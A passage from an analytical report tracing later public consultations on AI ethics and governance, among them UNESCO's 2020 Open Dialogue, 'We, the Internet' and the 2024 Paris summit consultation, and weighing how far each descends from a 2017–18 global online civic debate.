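The AI Civic Forum, at least as planned, was the debate's most direct successor. The Future Society presented it in November 2019 at the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly meeting on international cooperation, which had selected 116 projects from more than 800 applications. Its two partners on the project, both from Québec, were Algora Lab, an ethics laboratory at the Université de Montréal that works with the AI institute Mila, and the Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI, a research network.

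The link to the debate is documented, because The Future Society led both. Miailhe presented the Forum on a panel, and The Future Society again described its approach as "collective intelligence". But the Forum had a different design, which would combine online deliberation with face-to-face workshops and courses on AI, close to the mixture Escoubes had recommended in 2018. The Future Society did not mention the debate in its announcement, so it is unclear whether the design came from its own experience or from its partners' habits.

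The Forum also had a more definite recipient than the debate, whose report was to go to governments. The Forum's first consultation was to "directly feed into" a standard on AI ethics that UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had just decided to write. UNESCO therefore had a more immediate use for comments than those governments did. The Future Society named Sasha Rubel of UNESCO as a partner, and she spoke about the project on her own panel.

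The Future Society did not announce how it would choose participants or how many it wanted, and there is no record of a consultation under the Forum's name. Sacha Alanoca, who co-led the project, later listed it among her work in an OECD biography, *Sacha Alanoca*, but did not mention any participants or results.

### UNESCO's Open Dialogue

Algora Lab and Mila ran a consultation on UNESCO's text, the Open Dialogue on AI Ethics, from 15 July to 10 August 2020, according to Algora Lab's *ODAI UNESCO* (2020). *Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' own study, reports 611 participants from 54 countries.

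This was probably the consultation planned for the Forum. It had the same purpose and the same Montréal partners, and the people involved already knew each other. Paris IAS's programme for a June 2019 round table, *Réussir un développement équitable et inclusif de l'intelligence artificielle* (2019), lists Algora Lab's director, Marc-Antoine Dilhac, for the introduction and Miailhe for the conclusion. Alanoca moderated, and a senior UNESCO official was on the panel.

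The Future Society, however, does not appear in the records of 2020. In Mila's *Global consultation on AI ethics* (2020), a Québec minister says UNESCO chose Mila and Algora Lab, and the notice mentions neither The Future Society nor the Forum. Noiseau and colleagues name the governments of Québec and Canada and Mila as funders. Algora Lab's *Public Consultation on UNESCO's Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2020) lists UNESCO, its Canadian commission, the university and the Québec government as backers of one session. According to Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI*, even the guide to the method came from the Forum's two Québec partners, working with the Canadian research organisation CIFAR.

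The Québec partners most likely carried out the plan under another name, without The Future Society as an organiser. UNESCO may also have chosen the Montréal laboratories independently of the Forum. Staff of The Future Society could have helped informally, but they have no documented role. The debate may have helped the Open Dialogue indirectly, by giving The Future Society the experience and contacts it used to promote the Forum to UNESCO.

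The Open Dialogue's method had a separate origin in the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, and the claim that the Global Civic Debate supplied it is unsupported. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Dilhac told Canadian parliamentarians that the university group behind the declaration began consulting citizens in February 2018. Over eight months it held more than 20 events, mainly in Québec, and more than 500 people attended its workshops, where they discussed near-future scenarios and the ethical problems these raised. The group could have known of the Global Civic Debate, which was still running when the consultations began, but scenario workshops have little in common with voting on proposals in an online forum.

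In the Open Dialogue, participants read an illustrated scenario and then considered whether the relevant recommendations in UNESCO's draft covered the main ethical questions, fitted the case and could work in practice. They could also suggest new wording or policies. This format gave them less freedom than the debate's open questions, but it gave UNESCO's drafters comments on particular passages.

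The team held 37 workshops of two and three-quarter hours each, for 287 people in total. Another 324 people joined 11 "délibinaires", larger sessions of about two hours that were halfway between a workshop and a webinar. If everyone stayed to the end, participants averaged about 2 hours 20 minutes each, roughly twice the debate's average of 69 minutes of learning time. Noiseau and colleagues concede that the shorter sessions left less time for argument and did not fully count as deliberation, so the comparison slightly favours the Open Dialogue.

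The team found local facilitators through academic, professional, diplomatic and personal networks, and the facilitators helped to find participants, so the participants were not a random sample. Each group was supposed to balance men and women, include young people and members of marginalised communities, and cover several occupations. Overall, 49% of participants were women and 51% were men, but 73% had a university degree. In a survey after the sessions, 65% of respondents were between 18 and 34. These figures show a clear bias towards young graduates. The debate's executive summary has no such figures.

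Some of the strongest criticism came from a session for Indigenous participants from several countries. They called UNESCO's process tokenistic and objected that it had consulted them late, on a document written without them. Some thought the results had been decided in advance. Noiseau and colleagues largely accept the point about timing. It shows a drawback of consulting on behalf of a body that is ready to receive the results. By the time there is a draft to comment on, someone else has already chosen its subject and structure.

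Noiseau and colleagues also call the Open Dialogue the first international civic deliberation on AI ethics. This is defensible on a strict definition of deliberation, which the Global Civic Debate did not meet. But they cite the Montréal Declaration as an earlier example of consulting citizens and omit the debate, although their laboratory had worked with its organiser a year before. That would have been the natural place to acknowledge anything they had borrowed from the debate.

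### What changed in UNESCO's draft

UNESCO's expert group published a first version in May 2020 and a revised one on 7 September. UNESCO says in the introduction to the revision, *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that it took account of more than 50,000 comments. They came from an online consultation with over 800 responses, regional meetings with over 500 participants, and the workshops, where UNESCO counts about 500 people instead of 611. Mila had reported in July that UNESCO hoped to consult more than 50,000 *people*. UNESCO reached roughly 1,900, counting each online response as one person.

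According to Noiseau and colleagues, the workshops contributed to the revised version. They highlight several concerns that participants passed on:

- inequalities of power between countries
- the local context in which a country applies the recommendation
- discrimination that affects people in more than one way at once, for example by race and sex
- information and communication, on which participants wanted more recommendations
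- the emotional and relational effects of AI systems

Parts of the revised draft fit this account. Its preamble says that low- and middle-income countries have been underrepresented in debates on AI ethics, and warns against neglecting local knowledge. But people in the regional meetings could easily have raised the same points, and UNESCO does not attribute changes to particular comments. There was also little time to use Algora Lab and Mila's report, which was due at the end of August, about a week before the date on the revised draft, though the experts may have seen workshop notes earlier. The workshops probably had some influence, but the published text does not show how much.

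UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the final recommendation in November 2021, according to CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Any claim that the 2017–18 debate influenced it is unsupported. The preamble to the 2020 draft names seven initiatives by companies, professional bodies and non-governmental organisations, among them the Montréal Declaration and IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. The Future Society's report is not one of them. The list gives only examples, but the report was evidently not considered a leading source.

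### "We, the Internet" and the 2025 coalition

Missions Publiques carried out the face-to-face debate about the internet that it had been planning in 2017. Its *We, the Internet* describes pilot workshops in more than 12 countries in 2018 and five more in 2019, one on each continent, about disinformation and digital identity. In 2020 the company held discussions in more than 80 countries on a single day, using the same method everywhere. Thousands of citizens and hundreds of representatives of organisations took part. AI was one of four subjects, alongside data and digital identity, disinformation, and internet governance. *We, the Internet* does not explain how the company chose the citizens.

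The project produced reports and five "key visions" for the internet. Missions Publiques presented the 2019 results at the Internet Governance Forum. It also credits the 2018 participants with getting the environment onto the forum's 2020 agenda, though many others were asking for the same thing. In connection with 2020, the company says that discussions among organisations contributed to a report by the UN's High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation. But that report dates from 2019, so the company may mean earlier discussions or the UN's later work on the same subject.

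The evidence does not support a link between the Missions Publiques consultation and the Global Civic Debate. Missions Publiques had a plan for its consultation before the debate ended, designed it in response to objections to online debates, and mentions neither the debate nor The Future Society in its account. UNESCO and the European Commission were among Missions Publiques's partners, so officials there may have heard about both projects.

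The coalition that Missions Publiques launched with Stanford in February 2025 is more ambitious. Its first round was meant to bring together over 10,000 citizens from more than 100 countries. Some would join local citizens' assemblies, and others would take part in deliberative polling, in which a sample of people answer the same survey before and after discussing the subject. France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom supported the coalition. At the launch it had completed only a trial assembly of 70 students. Missions Publiques traces the coalition's purpose to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement that called for a global dialogue on AI governance, and does not mention the 2017–18 debate.

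### The consultation before the Paris summit

The Future Society held another public consultation in 2024, before the AI Action Summit that France hosted in February 2025. It worked with Make.org, a French platform for online consultations; the French digital council CNNum; the AI & Society Institute; and a Sciences Po research centre on technology. The French presidency was also a partner, and the insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent supported the project. According to the announcement, *Launch of an Open Consultation to Engage Citizens, Academics, and Civil Society*, people could take part in English or French from 18 September to 15 November.

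The public submitted ideas on Make.org and voted on them, much as participants in the debate had done on Assembl. The Future Society led the expert part, in which academics and organisations sent written contributions on the Summit's themes. In its summary of the results, it counts more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts. Both groups were largely self-selected, so although the citizens' part was nearly five times as large as the 2017–18 debate, it was no more representative by design.

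The Future Society and CNNum worked on both the debate and the later consultation, so the organisational link is documented. The link in method is weaker, because many websites let people submit and vote on ideas, and Make.org, not The Future Society, ran that part. Neither the announcement nor the summary mentions the earlier debate.

The organisers reported five priorities:

- global governance, including scientific cooperation on AI risks and a larger role for civil society and poorer countries
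- shared safety standards, with a report card on whether companies keep their commitments
- education about AI and an international task force on jobs
- environmental sustainability, including mandatory efficiency standards
- AI in the public interest, especially for healthcare, climate action and fighting disinformation

The summary does not separate the citizens' proposals from the experts'. A report card on companies' commitments sounds like an expert's proposal, but readers cannot confirm this from the summary. Vote counts from Make.org would show which ideas had broad support among the citizens who took part.

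It is difficult to show that the Summit took up any particular proposal. The closing statement, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, covered three of the consultation's priorities: AI's energy use, its effects on work and AI in the public interest. It did not set mandatory efficiency standards. Some overlap was inevitable, because the organisers had asked experts to write about themes already chosen for the Summit. Some influence on the agenda is still plausible, because the French presidency's partnership gave the consultation a direct route to the Summit's organisers.

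| Consultation | Participants | Selection | Recipient | Link to the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Civic Debate, 2017–18 | 2,200 | Open to anyone | Governments and international bodies | |
| AI Civic Forum, 2019 | None recorded | Not announced | UNESCO (planned) | Documented: same lead organiser |
| Open Dialogue, 2020 | 611 | Local networks, with aims for balance | UNESCO | Plausible through the Forum; unsupported for method |
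| "We, the Internet", 2020 | Thousands | Not described | Internet Governance Forum and UN | Unsupported |
| Paris consultation, 2024 | Over 10,000 citizens and 200 experts | Mostly open to anyone | Summit organisers | Documented: two organisations in common |

### The idea of a scientific panel

The proposal for an Intergovernmental Panel on AI had the most prominent later history of anything in the debate's report, but The Future Society was not alone in making it. France and Canada called for an international study group on AI in June 2018, three months before the report came out, and in December they announced an "International Panel on AI". Macron also announced a scientific conference, held in Paris in October 2019, partly to inform the future organisation's work, according to CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*. The plan became the Global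 Partnership on AI, which began in June 2020 and concentrated more on expert projects than on regular scientific assessments. The debate may have contributed, since two French public bodies were partners in it and Hodes had shown officials interim summaries, but anyone familiar with the climate panel could have had the same idea. The Future Society later worked for the Partnership, including on a publication about AI in the pandemic that Alanoca led, but this does not show that it helped create the Partnership. The UN eventually set up something closer to the 2018 proposal. Secretary-General António Guterres announced in February 2026 that the General Assembly had confirmed his 40 nominees to an independent scientific panel, and another speaker at the same session compared it to the climate panel, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). The UN panel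 produced a preliminary report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6–7 July 2026, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. The claim that this panel came from the debate is unsupported, and the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, who is now the panel's co-chair, was a more immediate precedent.

### Whether recent reviews mention the debate

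People who now campaign for public participation in AI governance mostly look to other examples. Connected by Data, a British group that wants communities to have more say over data, published a review of the options in 2024. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* summarises five of them, including a global citizens' assembly and "a technology-enabled collective intelligence process". The summary does not mention the Global Civic Debate, although it would be an obvious early example of such a process.

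The group's 2026 white paper with other organisations, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, proposes a permanent "citizens' track" that would connect local discussions of AI to UN meetings and summits. In the summary, Davies says the paper draws on climate governance and a new collection of cases. The summary doesn't mention the debate either, but it has little room for examples, so the omission is weak evidence about how well the group and its partners know the debate.

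The PAVE Case Book covers more than 80 participatory projects on AI, with over 200,000 participants. It is limited to the past five years, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The debate and the Open Dialogue are too old to qualify, so the debate's omission does not reflect its importance. The paper's acknowledgements are slightly more informative, because they credit the "pioneers" of the global citizens' assembly on food systems and climate as an inspiration. This suggests today's campaigners trace their approach more to citizens' assemblies than to open online debates.
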